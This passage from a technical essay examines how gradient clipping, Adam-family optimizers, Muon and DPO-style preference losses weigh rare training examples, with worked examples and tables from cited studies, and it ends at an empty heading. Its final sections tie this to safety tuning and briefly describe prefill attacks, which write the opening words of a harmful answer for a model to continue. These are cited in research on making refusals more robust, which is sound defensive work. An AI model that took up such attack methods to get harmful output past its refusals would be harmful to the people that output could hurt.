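The model has moved only a tenth of the way to the right answer. With batches of eight, a batch with one rare example has a gradient a little above the threshold, and $x$ settles at 0.084. With batches of 32, the gradient exceeds the threshold only when a batch has at least four rare examples. That happens in about three batches out of 10,000, and $x$ settles almost exactly at 0.1.

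Mukherjee and Liu (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping and Additive Noise*, proved a more encouraging result under the stronger assumption that a step's gradient never differs from the true average by more than a fixed amount. If the clipping threshold is higher than that amount and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the average gradient does approach zero.

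In the one-parameter example, a rare example's gradient differs from the average by 9.9, so this condition requires a threshold above 9.9. The guarantee holds because clipping at that level no longer affects rare examples once $x$ is near the right answer. Koloskova and colleagues note that a single outlier in a dataset can make the required bound very large. Larger batches don't lower this bound, since a batch could consist entirely of rare examples, however unlikely that is.

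### What Adam cancels

The calculations so far assume plain gradient descent, but most language-model training uses Adam or its close relative AdamW, which is also Hugging Face's default for DPO. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: $m$, the average of its recent gradients, and $v$, the average of their squares. Apart from a correction early in training, each step is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon},$$

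where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If clipping multiplies every batch gradient by the same factor $c$, then $m$ becomes $cm$ and $\sqrt{v}$ becomes $c\sqrt{v}$, so the factor cancels and the step barely changes. If a developer cut the gradient norm from 50 to 1 at every step, the model would learn almost exactly what it would have learned without clipping.

The cancellation isn't perfect, because $\varepsilon$ doesn't shrink with the gradients. In a model with 30 billion parameters, a gradient of norm 1 has entries of about $6 \times 10^{-6}$ on average, roughly 600 times Hugging Face's default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. The imperfect cancellation would matter only for parameters whose gradients are much smaller than this average.

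Adam doesn't cancel variation in the clip factor between steps. With $\beta_2$ at its usual 0.999, a squared gradient takes about 700 steps to lose half its influence on $v$. The denominator is therefore nearly the same from one step to the next, and can't compensate when the clip factor drops from 1 to 0.5 between them. In the worked example, a batch with a rare pair still gets half the multiplier of a batch without one, so clipping reduces the rare pair's relative influence about as much as it does under plain gradient descent. (Adam also has its own bias in how it treats infrequent gradients.) If the norm drifts slowly over thousands of steps, $v$ mostly adjusts to the change. The effect of clipping under Adam therefore depends on how the clip factor for batches with rare cases compares with the clip factor for other batches in the same stretch of training.

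Clipping can also protect the batches that come after a large gradient. Suppose a parameter usually receives gradients of about 1, and one batch gives it a gradient of 100. Its $v$ rises from 1 to about 11, which shortens the following steps to about 30% of their normal length, and recovery takes well over a thousand steps. If clipping had reduced the spike to 2, $v$ would hardly have changed, and any rare cases in later batches would have benefited from the longer steps.

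Adam cannot cancel per-example clipping, because the clip factor differs between examples within a step. This is consistent with the image-adaptation experiments, where adding per-example clipping to Adam raised the classifier's accuracy from 62.2% to 64.5%.

### Gradient norms in a real training pipeline

The Cantonese project provides unusually complete data on how often clipping takes effect. Cheng and colleagues started from two models in the open Qwen3 family, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which it uses only about 3 billion for any given token. They recorded the norm of the batch gradient before clipping, with the threshold always set to 1.0.

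| Stage | Model | Batch | Norm before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 8B | 64 packed sequences | always far below 1 |
| Supervised tuning | 30B | 128 packed sequences | about 6 at first, then about 0.37, above 1 at a few isolated steps |
| DPO | 8B | 16 pairs | varied across four orders of magnitude |
| DPO | 30B | 32 pairs | about 50 throughout |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 8B | 192 responses | median 0.3, above 1 at isolated steps |

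Clipping had almost no effect in supervised tuning. The 8B model's highest gradient norm after warm-up was about a tenth of the threshold, so clipping didn't cause any failure to learn from rare examples in that model. Nobile and Grohs found much the same with an image classifier. Whole-batch clipping affected only 0.13% of gradients, and the model trained much as it did without clipping.

The norms in DPO were about 100 times as high. One likely reason is that supervised tuning usually averages the loss over tokens, while DPO normally sums the log-probabilities of a whole response and multiplies the total by a constant, which was 0.1 in these runs. A 1,000-token response could therefore produce a gradient up to 100 times as large as under averaging. NVIDIA notes that using the total gives longer sequences more influence. If this explanation is right, length may matter as much as rarity in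 determining which batches exceed the threshold. The DPO batches were also much smaller. The 8B model saw 16 pairs per step in DPO, compared with about 280 examples in supervised tuning, where each packed sequence held several examples.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that clipping was active at nearly every DPO step. That clearly holds for the 30B model, but the 8B model's gradient norm repeatedly dropped below the clipping threshold after the first fifth of the run and was logged as zero at some steps.

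The 30B run was clipped more heavily, with a roughly constant clip factor of about 0.02. Because the factor barely varied, Adam would have cancelled most of its effect, assuming the team used AdamW for DPO as they had for supervised tuning. Clipping therefore probably changed the balance between examples very little in that run.

The 8B run is more worrying. In 88% of its pairs, one response contained a block of reasoning and the other didn't, whereas only 1.3% of the 30B model's pairs differed in this way. The 8B model learned the distinction quickly, and by step 50 of 724 it ranked every pair in its training batches correctly. From then on, most pairs had almost no gradient, and most of the signal came from occasional batches that contained a pair the model had not yet learned. These batches had large norms, so their clip factor could be far below 1, while it was 1 for batches the model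 had already learned.

Suppose three batches have gradient norms of 0.01, 1 and 100. Clipping reduces the last norm to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The batch that the model handles worst had 100 times the influence of the middle one. After clipping, it has the same influence as the middle one, but still 100 times that of the batch that the model has mastered. The pairs that the model still gets wrong therefore continue to influence training, but clipping removes most of the difference in influence between slightly wrong and badly wrong pairs.

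Small batches make this worse. If 15 of the 16 pairs have almost no gradient and one has a gradient of length $G$, the batch gradient has a norm of about $G/16$. Clipping takes effect when $G$ exceeds 16, and the whole reduction falls on that one pair. Whole-batch clipping then amounts to per-example clipping with a threshold of 16, so the run would be closer to a batch size of 1 than 16 in the batch-size table. Cheng and colleagues also made only one pass through the preference data, so the model never saw a clipped pair again, although it may have seen similar ones.

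The run shows that ordinary preference training, at the default threshold, can produce the uneven clip factors that the argument depends on. It isn't direct evidence that the 8B model learned less about a rare category. An AI judge scored the responses mainly for completeness and for the quality and language of their reasoning, so these weren't safety data. Each norm also describes a whole batch, so the peaks can't be traced to particular pairs.

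Other developers could check their own runs fairly easily. Hugging Face's tool already logs the norm before clipping, and with a threshold of 1, the clip factor is 1 divided by that norm whenever the norm exceeds 1. But the tool logs only every ten steps by default, and measuring an effective weight would require the norm at every step and a list of the examples in each batch.

### Clipping the pieces of a batch

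When a large batch doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, developers add up the gradients of smaller micro-batches, a technique called gradient accumulation. The usual advice is to clip only once, at the end, out of concern that clipping each micro-batch's gradient would bias the total.

Nobile and Grohs compared clipping once per batch with clipping once per micro-batch on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Each batch had 512 text sequences, split into 64 micro-batches of eight. They trained for 5,000 steps with AdamW and a clipping threshold of 1.0.

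| Learning rate | Validation loss, clipping once | Validation loss, clipping each micro-batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 3.3495 | 3.3405 |
| 0.0008 | 3.3114 | 3.3059 |
| 0.0010 | 3.2922 | 3.2830 |

Clipping each micro-batch was better at all three learning rates and added almost no computing time. The gains were small, though. A drop of 0.009 in this loss means the model assigns about 0.9% more probability to each correct token on average.

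The change could matter much more for rare cases, and average validation loss would not show it. Under the fixed norms of the worked example, a rare pair in a batch of 512 has an effective weight of 0.99 if the code clips the whole batch once. If the code clips each micro-batch of eight, the weight falls to 0.52, because the rare pair shares its clip factor with only seven others. Adam can't correct this, because the clip factor varies within a single step.

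Clipping each micro-batch separately gets closer to per-example clipping, and to its error in direction, as the micro-batches get smaller. In preference training, a micro-batch can be a single pair. Cheng and colleagues built each of the 8B model's DPO batches from 16 such micro-batches. If a developer with that set-up moved the clipping step inside the accumulation loop, perhaps by accident, the result would be exactly per-example clipping.

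### Thresholds that follow the norm

A fixed threshold can be too strict early in training and too loose later, when the typical gradient norm has fallen, so some methods set the threshold from the norms of recent batches.

AutoClip, an early example, sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of all the gradient norms so far. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, it clips about one batch in ten even if training is stable. If a rare category appears in 5% of batches and those batches have the largest norms, AutoClip would shrink the gradients of all of them.

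Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, propose a method that reacts only to spikes. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the batch norm, and measures how unusual a new norm is by

$$z = \frac{\|\bar g\| - \mu}{s}.$$

If $z$ is 2.5 or less, the method leaves the gradient alone. Otherwise it rescales the gradient to the norm

$$\mu + \frac{2.5^2}{z}\,s.$$

The more extreme the spike, the closer the result is to the mean. Suppose recent norms have averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

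| Norm before clipping | $z$ | Norm after a fixed threshold of 1 | Norm after ZClip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 3.0 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Under a fixed threshold, a batch with a larger gradient never produces a shorter step than a batch with a smaller one. ZClip reverses this order for spikes, so the batch with a norm of 3 produces a shorter step than the batch with a norm of 0.7.

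ZClip makes training more stable. When Kumar and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model at a high learning rate, training failed early both without clipping and with a fixed clipping threshold of 1, but remained stable with ZClip. This stability also matters for rare cases, because a model whose training collapses learns nothing useful about them.

Kumar and colleagues justify shrinking the largest spikes hardest by arguing that a very high norm generally indicates noise. That is sometimes true, as in one of Cheng and colleagues' failed attempts at reinforcement learning, where the 30B model's norm reached 643. Cheng and colleagues blamed a mismatch between the software that generated the responses and the software that trained on them. Kumar and colleagues also cite Google's experience with its 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, where replaying the batch that had set off a loss spike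 did not reliably cause another one.

But some spikes depend on the data. During continued pre-training, Cheng and colleagues gave their two models the same batches in the same order, and the gradient norm spiked at the same steps in both. A higher learning rate made the spikes larger but didn't change when they occurred. Something in those batches evidently caused the spikes, but it could just as easily have been corrupted text as a rare and valuable example.

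Kumar and colleagues designed ZClip for pre-training, with batches of 2,048 sequences, and they assume that gradient norms over a short window are roughly normally distributed. The 8B model's DPO norms were far from normally distributed. Suppose ZClip had been running during part of such a run when the mean and standard deviation of the norms were both 0.01, and a batch arrived with a norm of 100 because the model still ranked one pair wrongly. A fixed threshold would cut the norm to 1, but ZClip would cut it to about 0.01, so the pair would have no more influence on that step than a batch whose pairs the model already ranked correctly.

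## How Adam and related optimizers treat rare signals

Adam largely cancels a constant clip factor, but it also rescales gradients itself, with or without clipping, by dividing them by a separate number for each parameter. This can help or hurt a rare signal, depending mostly on how long the optimizer's memory is compared with the gap between the signal's appearances.

### A separate divisor for each parameter

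As described earlier, Adam moves each parameter by $-\eta\,m/\sqrt{v}$, ignoring the tiny constant $\varepsilon$. Two settings, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, control how quickly the running averages $m$ and $v$ forget old gradients. If the parameter's gradient at step $t$ is $g_t$, then

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

$\beta_1$ is usually 0.9, so $m$ reflects roughly the last 10 gradients. $v$ reflects about the last $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps. The standard recommendation of $\beta_2 = 0.999$ gives 1,000 steps. However, *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) lists GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the models trained with 0.95, which gives only 20.

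Two simpler methods help with the analysis. RMSProp is Adam with $\beta_1 = 0$, so it has no momentum. Sign descent moves every parameter up or down by exactly $\eta$, regardless of the gradient's size.

Under RMSProp, $v_t$ is always at least $(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$, so no gradient can move a parameter by more than $\eta/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$. That limit is about $32\eta$ at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $4.5\eta$ at 0.95. In the earlier example, where a parameter usually receives gradients of about 1 and then receives one of 100, the resulting step is about 30 times the ordinary length at 0.999 but only 4.5 times at 0.95. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ therefore works somewhat like clipping each parameter's step, and a lower $\beta_2$ makes the clip tighter.

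### How a rare gradient can lose

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a simple problem on which Adam fails. A single parameter must stay between −1 and 1. Its gradient is 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 on the other 100 steps. The gradients in each cycle add up to +10, so the parameter should move down to −1. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, Adam took it to +1, the worst possible value.

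The arithmetic is easier to follow without momentum. Once the cycle has settled, $\sqrt{v}$ is about 127 just after the large gradient, so that gradient moves the parameter down by $1010/127 \approx 8.0$ learning rates. Over the next 100 steps, $\sqrt{v}$ falls to about 77, and the small gradients each move the parameter up by between 0.08 and 0.13 learning rates, for a total of 10.2. Every cycle therefore ends about 2.3 learning rates further from the right answer. This happens because the large gradient raises $v$ before Adam divides by $\sqrt{v}$, so Adam divides it by a larger number than it uses for most of the small gradients.

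Adam also went to +1 when the large gradient arrived at random with 1% probability at each step. Reddi and colleagues acknowledge that they built the example carefully, but they were responding to a pattern people had noticed in real training, where a few batches produce large, informative gradients whose influence fades too quickly.

AMSGrad fixes this by dividing by the square root of the largest $v$ so far instead of the current one. The divisor then can't shrink between large gradients, so the gradient of 1010 and the gradients of −10 end up with the same divisor, and the parameter goes to −1 as it should.

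Heilman and Mohanty proved that Adam fails on some problem of this kind at every setting of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, even if no gradient is larger than 3. They use a gradient slightly above 2 once every three steps and −1 otherwise. The failure is minor because the large gradient barely outweighs the two small ones. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and no momentum, Adam goes the wrong way only if the large gradient is between 2 and about 2.00075. In the 101-step problem with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, by contrast, the large gradient must be about 130 times the size of the small ones for Adam to go the right way, when 100 times should be enough. The error becomes serious when the gap between large gradients is at least as long as the optimizer's memory.

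*On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) identifies a mistake in the original proof that AMSGrad converges and gives a new proof. Adam remains more widely used than AMSGrad.

### Gradient descent is slow on rare words

Despite the apparent drawbacks described so far, Adam has one large advantage over plain gradient descent for rare signals. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the words into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all ten groups.

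To check that word frequency was the cause, they produced the same effect with images. They started with a set of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images in each of 10 classes, on which both gradient descent and Adam brought the loss to zero. They then added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and putting a barcode in the corner, so that half of the images belonged to rare classes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. A larger image classifier behaved similarly when they made some of its classes much rarer than others.

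They explain the slowness with a toy problem in which each class $k$ has its own parameter $w_k$ and makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data. With a loss of $\tfrac12 w_k^2$ for each class, $t$ steps of gradient descent give

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1 - \eta\,\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}.$$

Suppose the most common class is 10% of the data and a rare one is 0.01%. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 10 fits the common class in one step, but diverges on that class if the rate is above 20. At a rate of 10, the rare class's error shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so removing 90% of it takes about 2,300 steps. Sign descent moves both classes' parameters at the same speed, because a class's share of the data, $\pi_k$, changes the size of its gradient but not the sign.

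Normalized gradient descent, one of the simpler methods in the comparison, rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length at every step, much like whole-batch clipping with a threshold so low that it always applies. It helped, but it did less than sign descent to close the gap between frequent and rare words. This is expected, because only Adam and sign descent change the relative sizes of the updates to different parameters.

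Adam's advantage also depends on the data. Kunstner and colleagues note that if all the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, gradient descent fits rare classes as fast as common ones. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) studied a simple next-word predictor. With natural word frequencies, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. The number sign descent needs grows with the square root of vocabulary size, so sign descent is about 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes. But when frequencies fall off more steeply than in natural text, sign descent can scale worse than gradient descent.

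### Where a rare token settles

A model can learn a rare word quickly and still assign it the wrong probability. Kar (2026) argues in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that rare tokens are a real-world instance of the problem that Reddi and colleagues constructed.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to a rare token. When another token is correct, the gradient on the rare token's logit is $p$, which pushes the logit down slightly. When the rare token is correct, the gradient is $p - 1$, which pushes the logit up strongly. Gradient descent adds these pushes, and they balance when $p$ equals the token's true frequency $q$.

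Kar works out where RMSProp settles instead. The derivation assumes that the token appears exactly once every $N$ steps, that $\varepsilon$ is zero, and that the learning rate is low enough that $p$ stays almost constant between appearances. It also covers only one parameter per token, a bias added to that token's logit.

With $B$ tokens in a batch, an appearance pushes the logit up by about $1/B$, which equals $Nq$. Afterwards $v$ shrinks by a factor of $\beta_2$ at every step. Let

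$$\kappa = N(1-\beta_2),$$

which is the gap between appearances divided by the length of the memory. When a fraction $s$ of the gap has passed, $\sqrt{v}$ has fallen to about $e^{-\kappa s/2}$ of its starting value, so each downward push of $p$ counts $e^{\kappa s/2}$ times as much as it did at the start. Over the whole gap, the downward pushes add up to

$$Np\int_0^1 e^{\kappa s/2}\,ds = Np\cdot\frac{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}{\kappa}.$$

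Setting this equal to the upward push $Nq$ gives

$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}.$$

For a token that appears every 100 steps, the result depends heavily on $\beta_2$:

| $\beta_2$ | Memory | $\kappa$ | Settled probability, as a share of true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.1 | 97.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1 | 77% |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 5 | 22% |

With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the last downward step before the token reappears is about 12 times as long as the first. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shortens the upward and downward steps by the same factor. Larger batches help because the token appears in more of them. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 4,096 tokens per batch, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 for every token with a frequency below about 12 per million. Under the same assumptions, AMSGrad settles at the true frequency, but sign descent indefinitely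 lowers the logit of any token that appears in fewer than half of the batches.

Kar's simulations matched the theory closely when the token arrived at exact intervals, and adding momentum made little difference. Random arrivals are more realistic, but they make some gaps much longer than average, and the downward steps keep growing during those gaps. With random arrivals in a model with 5,000 tokens, those near $\kappa = 5$ typically ended up at about 3% of their true frequency, compared with the 22% given by the formula. Tokens with $\kappa$ between roughly 0.2 and 1, though, received slightly more probability than their frequency. So for real data, the 22% in the table is probably too high, and the 77% may be too low.

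Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text with known probabilities, for 20,000 steps with 256 tokens per batch. The table shows typical results for tokens that appear less than once in 20 batches. The last column shows the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions as a whole were from the true probabilities and is zero for a perfect model.

| Optimizer | $\beta_2$ | Rare tokens' probability, as a share of their frequency | Distance from true probabilities |
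|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | none | 80% | 0.094 |
| AMSGrad | 0.95 | 87% | 0.124 |
| Adam | 0.999 | 94% | 0.159 |
| AdamW | 0.95 | 11% | 0.183 |
| Adam | 0.95 | 7% | 0.228 |

Gradient descent has no bias in theory, so Kar attributes its 80% to unfinished training. Differences of that size between optimizers therefore don't mean much, but the drop to 7% is far larger. That drop doesn't fully explain why Adam fitted the data less well, because Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ gave rare tokens about the right probability and still did worse overall than AMSGrad. The experiments are also very small (together they take under two hours on an ordinary processor), and Kar leaves open whether the bias is measurable in large language models.

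### Fast learning, biased endpoint

Kunstner and colleagues measured how fast training reduces the loss on rare words, and Kar measured the probabilities those words end up with. Adam can reduce the loss quickly and still leave rare words with poor final probabilities, because the same divisor affects both.

Suppose the memory is much longer than the gap, so that $v$ hardly changes between appearances. For a rare token, $\sqrt{v}$ is then about $1/(B\sqrt{N})$, and each appearance moves the logit by about $\eta\sqrt{N}$. The token appears once every $N$ steps, so its average upward speed is about $\eta/\sqrt{N}$. If a token becomes 100 times rarer, Adam learns it 10 times more slowly, whereas gradient descent learns it 100 times more slowly. The endpoint is almost unbiased, because the upward and downward pushes have nearly the same divisor. The bias appears when the memory is short enough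 for $v$ to fall substantially within a gap. With a long memory, Adam can therefore keep most of its speed on rare items with almost no bias.

In fine-tuning, the speed of learning may well matter more than the endpoint. Kar's simulations ran for between 20,000 and 400,000 steps, while the smaller model in the Cantonese project was trained with DPO for only 724. A run that short may end long before rare tokens reach their biased probabilities, especially because the model starts with reasonable probabilities from pre-training.

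A long memory can also be harmful. Kim (2026), in *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, analyses a problem in which the rare large gradients are noise that points away from the optimum and the frequent small ones point towards it. As in the earlier example of a spike, each large gradient shortens the useful steps that follow. Kim proves that with a memory of $M$ steps, the average remaining gradient under Adam is at least $\tfrac12 M^{-1/2}$ (for suitably small steps), while sign descent, which has no memory, reduces it to the order of $1/M$. In Reddi and colleagues' problem, the rare gradient pointed towards the optimum and a short memory caused the harm. Adam's divisor depends only on the sizes of past gradients, so no single value of $\beta_2$ suits both problems.

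### Muon and rare directions

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. It averages the gradient matrix over recent steps and factors the result as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, which splits it into independent directions whose strengths are on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. Muon then sets every nonzero strength to 1 and uses $UV^\top$ as the update. Developers usually apply it to a model's hidden layers and use Adam for the output layer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers have adopted it.

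A small example shows how this differs from Adam. Suppose a model has to store two facts in the same four weights, and that one fact makes up 99% of the data and the other 1%. Early in training, the update might look like this:

$$G = \frac{0.99}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{0.01}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.49\\0.49&0.50\end{pmatrix}$$

Gradient descent learns the frequent fact 99 times as fast. Sign descent turns every entry of the gradient into 1, which is the frequent fact's pattern, so the update contains none of the rare fact's pattern. Muon produces the identity matrix, which contains both patterns in equal amounts. If each fact had its own weight, the gradient would have 0.99 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and sign descent would also treat the facts equally. Unlike Muon's, Adam's treatment of rare facts can therefore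 depend on how the model encodes them.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this for a one-layer model and tested it on a language model with 160 million parameters. The model had to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared in the training data far more often than others. With every optimizer, the model did nearly perfectly on the people who appeared most. On the rare ones, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did much better than Adam. Most of Muon's gain came from using it on the parts of the network that store facts, which are the feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices of attention.

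Muon's advantage on rare classes may partly be that it learns them earlier. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on data where common classes had 20 times as many images as rare ones. Muon did better on the rare classes than two methods that normalize the update differently, especially early in training. In their linear model, a simplified Muon and gradient descent eventually reach the same solution. An early lead would still be useful in fine-tuning because fine-tuning is short.

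Part of an example can also be rare, even when the whole example is not. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied facts such as "the capital of France is Paris", which combine a subject with a relation. Every fact was equally common, but with 64 subjects and 16 relations, each subject appeared a quarter as often as each relation. Gradient descent took about twice as long to learn what depended on the subject as what depended on the relation, while a simplified Muon learned both at nearly the same time. Sign descent's results again varied with the encoding, and sign descent sometimes learned the rarer part first.

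Learning everything at the same rate has drawbacks. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with an extra bright pixel whose position gave away the label. The network relied mainly on the digit's shape when trained with gradient descent, and mainly on the pixel when trained with Muon. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon became the better choice. They also trained networks on a simple task with seven input formats and seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with gradient descent also handled the other 35, while one trained with a simplified Muon fitted the 14 perfectly but failed to generalize.

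It isn't known whether Muon also avoids Adam's biased endpoint. For a matrix with a single entry, Muon reduces to sign descent with momentum, and Heilman and Mohanty showed that this method fails on their counterexample. Kar's tests of rare-token probabilities didn't include Muon.

### From rare words to rare requests

A refusal to an unusual request mostly uses common words, such as "I", "can't" and "help". In safety tuning these words appear in most batches, so $\kappa$ is close to zero for them and Kar's bias hardly applies. The request is the rare part, and the model's inner layers have to learn to link it to a refusal. Kar and Kunstner et al. studied rare outputs, so their results carry over only if something similar happens to the parameters that form this link.

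Many of those parameters probably serve other requests too. Those requests then determine most of $v$, so Adam behaves like gradient descent with a fixed learning rate for each parameter. The rare request gets neither the extra speed nor the bias. If a parameter matters only for the rare request, its gradients are close to zero the rest of the time. Adam therefore enlarges the rare request's gradients, which speeds up learning, and other requests don't undo the updates in between.

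The opposing push that this bias requires could come from harmless requests that resemble the dangerous one. Suppose the training data has one question about making a poison for every few hundred ordinary chemistry questions, and each ordinary question pushes the model slightly away from refusing. While the model can't tell the two kinds apart, an optimizer with a short memory would favour the ordinary questions, as in Kar's analysis. Once the model can tell them apart, the gradients from both kinds shrink and the conflict disappears.

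The conflict persists when annotators disagree about the same request, since no feature of the request can separate their labels. But dissenting labels usually aren't rare enough for Adam's bias to matter. Suppose a model sees one label on the same question at every step, and every fifth label dissents. By Kar's equations, RMSProp with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ would settle at about 19% probability for the dissenting view instead of 20%.

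The invented biographies are a closer match to rare safety cases, because the person in the question is rare while the answer, such as a birthday or an employer, may use ordinary words. On that evidence, Adam should learn a rare link faster than gradient descent, and Muon faster still. The match is imperfect because a model only has to memorize a biography, while a developer wants refusals to carry over to dangerous requests absent from the training data. The simplified Muon failed at that kind of transfer in the test with 49 combinations.

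## Preference losses and minority annotator views

Preference losses give larger gradients to pairs the model ranks wrongly than to pairs it ranks correctly. This helps the model learn rare cases it hasn't learned yet. When annotators disagree, it also lets a few dissenting labels limit how far a larger number of majority labels move the model. Clipping each pair's gradient separately weakens both effects.

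### How hard each pair pushes

Let $d = r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$ be the reward margin, which is positive when the model agrees with the label. The loss $-\log\sigma(d)$ changes with $d$ at the rate $-\sigma(-d)$, so by the chain rule the pair's gradient is

$$g = -\,\sigma(-d)\;\nabla_\theta\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The weight $\sigma(-d)$ is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label.

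| Reward margin $d$ | Model's probability for the label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

DPO uses the same loss, but gives a response $y$ the score $\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its frozen copy, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model near that copy. The model and the copy start out identical, so every pair begins with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. Suppose training then brings the common pairs to a margin of 4, while a rare kind, one pair in a thousand, stays at 0. Each rare pair then has about 28 times the weight of a common one. If the pairs are otherwise alike, the rare kind's share of the summed gradient norms has risen from 0.1% to about 2.7%.

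The other factor in the gradient measures how sensitive the margin is to the model's parameters. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) showed that this sensitivity grows with the distance between the two responses in the model's final layer. Among pairs on which a reward model was equally wrong, those with less similar responses produced larger gradients. The two responses in a safety pair tend to be far apart, because a refusal is very different from a harmful answer. Two solutions to a coding problem may differ by one character, so reasoning pairs get much weaker updates.

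Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by this distance, relative to a running average. They compared it with whole-batch clipping in a 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on 80,000 pairs, and measured how often the model ranked test pairs correctly.

| Training | Safety pairs | Reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 77.97% | 75.41% |
| Whole-batch clipping | 77.57% | 77.96% |
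| NormBT | 77.97% | 80.71% |

This directly measures clipping's effect on safety accuracy in preference training, and the effect is too small to distinguish from chance. When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison between the standard loss and NormBT with five random seeds, the standard error of the difference on safety pairs was 0.49 points. They trained with plain gradient descent and momentum in batches of 256, so Adam can't have hidden an effect, although the large batches may have. The score also averages over all safety pairs, so it could hide a drop in accuracy on an unusual harm.

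### When a learned pair isn't a safe one

The weight on a preference pair falls once the model separates the two responses, which can happen before the model behaves safely. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) identifies two such flaws in DPO's gradients.

One flaw of DPO is that it stops reinforcing a refusal too early. If the refusal's score before conversion to a probability has risen by $C$ more than the harmful response's, the pair's gradient weight is at most about $e^{-\beta C}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, a lead of 10 makes the weight less than 0.007. DPO also has no term that directly penalizes responses outside the training pairs, so updates that separate the two listed responses can make a third one more likely, and it may also be harmful.

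Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time and gives the harmful answer in the training pair 10% of the time. Training cuts the harmful answer to 0.001% and the refusal to 0.5%. The margin is now about 4.3 and the weight 0.014, so DPO hardly trains on the pair any more, although the model refuses half as often as before. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) note in *GAW-PO* that several groups have seen the chosen response become less likely during DPO while the preference objective improved. This happens partly because DPO penalizes every token of the rejected response, including wording it shares with the chosen response.

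The result of DPO also depends on the starting model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that if the frozen copy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, DPO can reach a low loss while the trained model still does the same. For example, the copy might make a harmful answer $e^{20}$ times as likely as the refusal. If training reduces that factor to $e^{10}$, the margin at $\beta = 0.5$ is 5 and the weight is under 0.01, yet the harmful answer is still about 22,000 times as likely. This starting point seems especially likely for a rare harm that earlier safety training missed.

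Zhao, Cai and colleagues propose DOOR, which trains the refusal with the ordinary next-token loss and pushes the harmful answer down separately, so the upward push on the refusal's score has a constant weight of 1, whatever the margin. In tests on two open models, DOOR kept the success rate low for attacks that write the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, at every opening length from 3 to 25 tokens. The constant weight keeps reinforcing a rare refusal after the margin has widened, but it does the same for common refusals, so the rare pair loses some of its relative advantage.

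### Annotators who split 80 to 20

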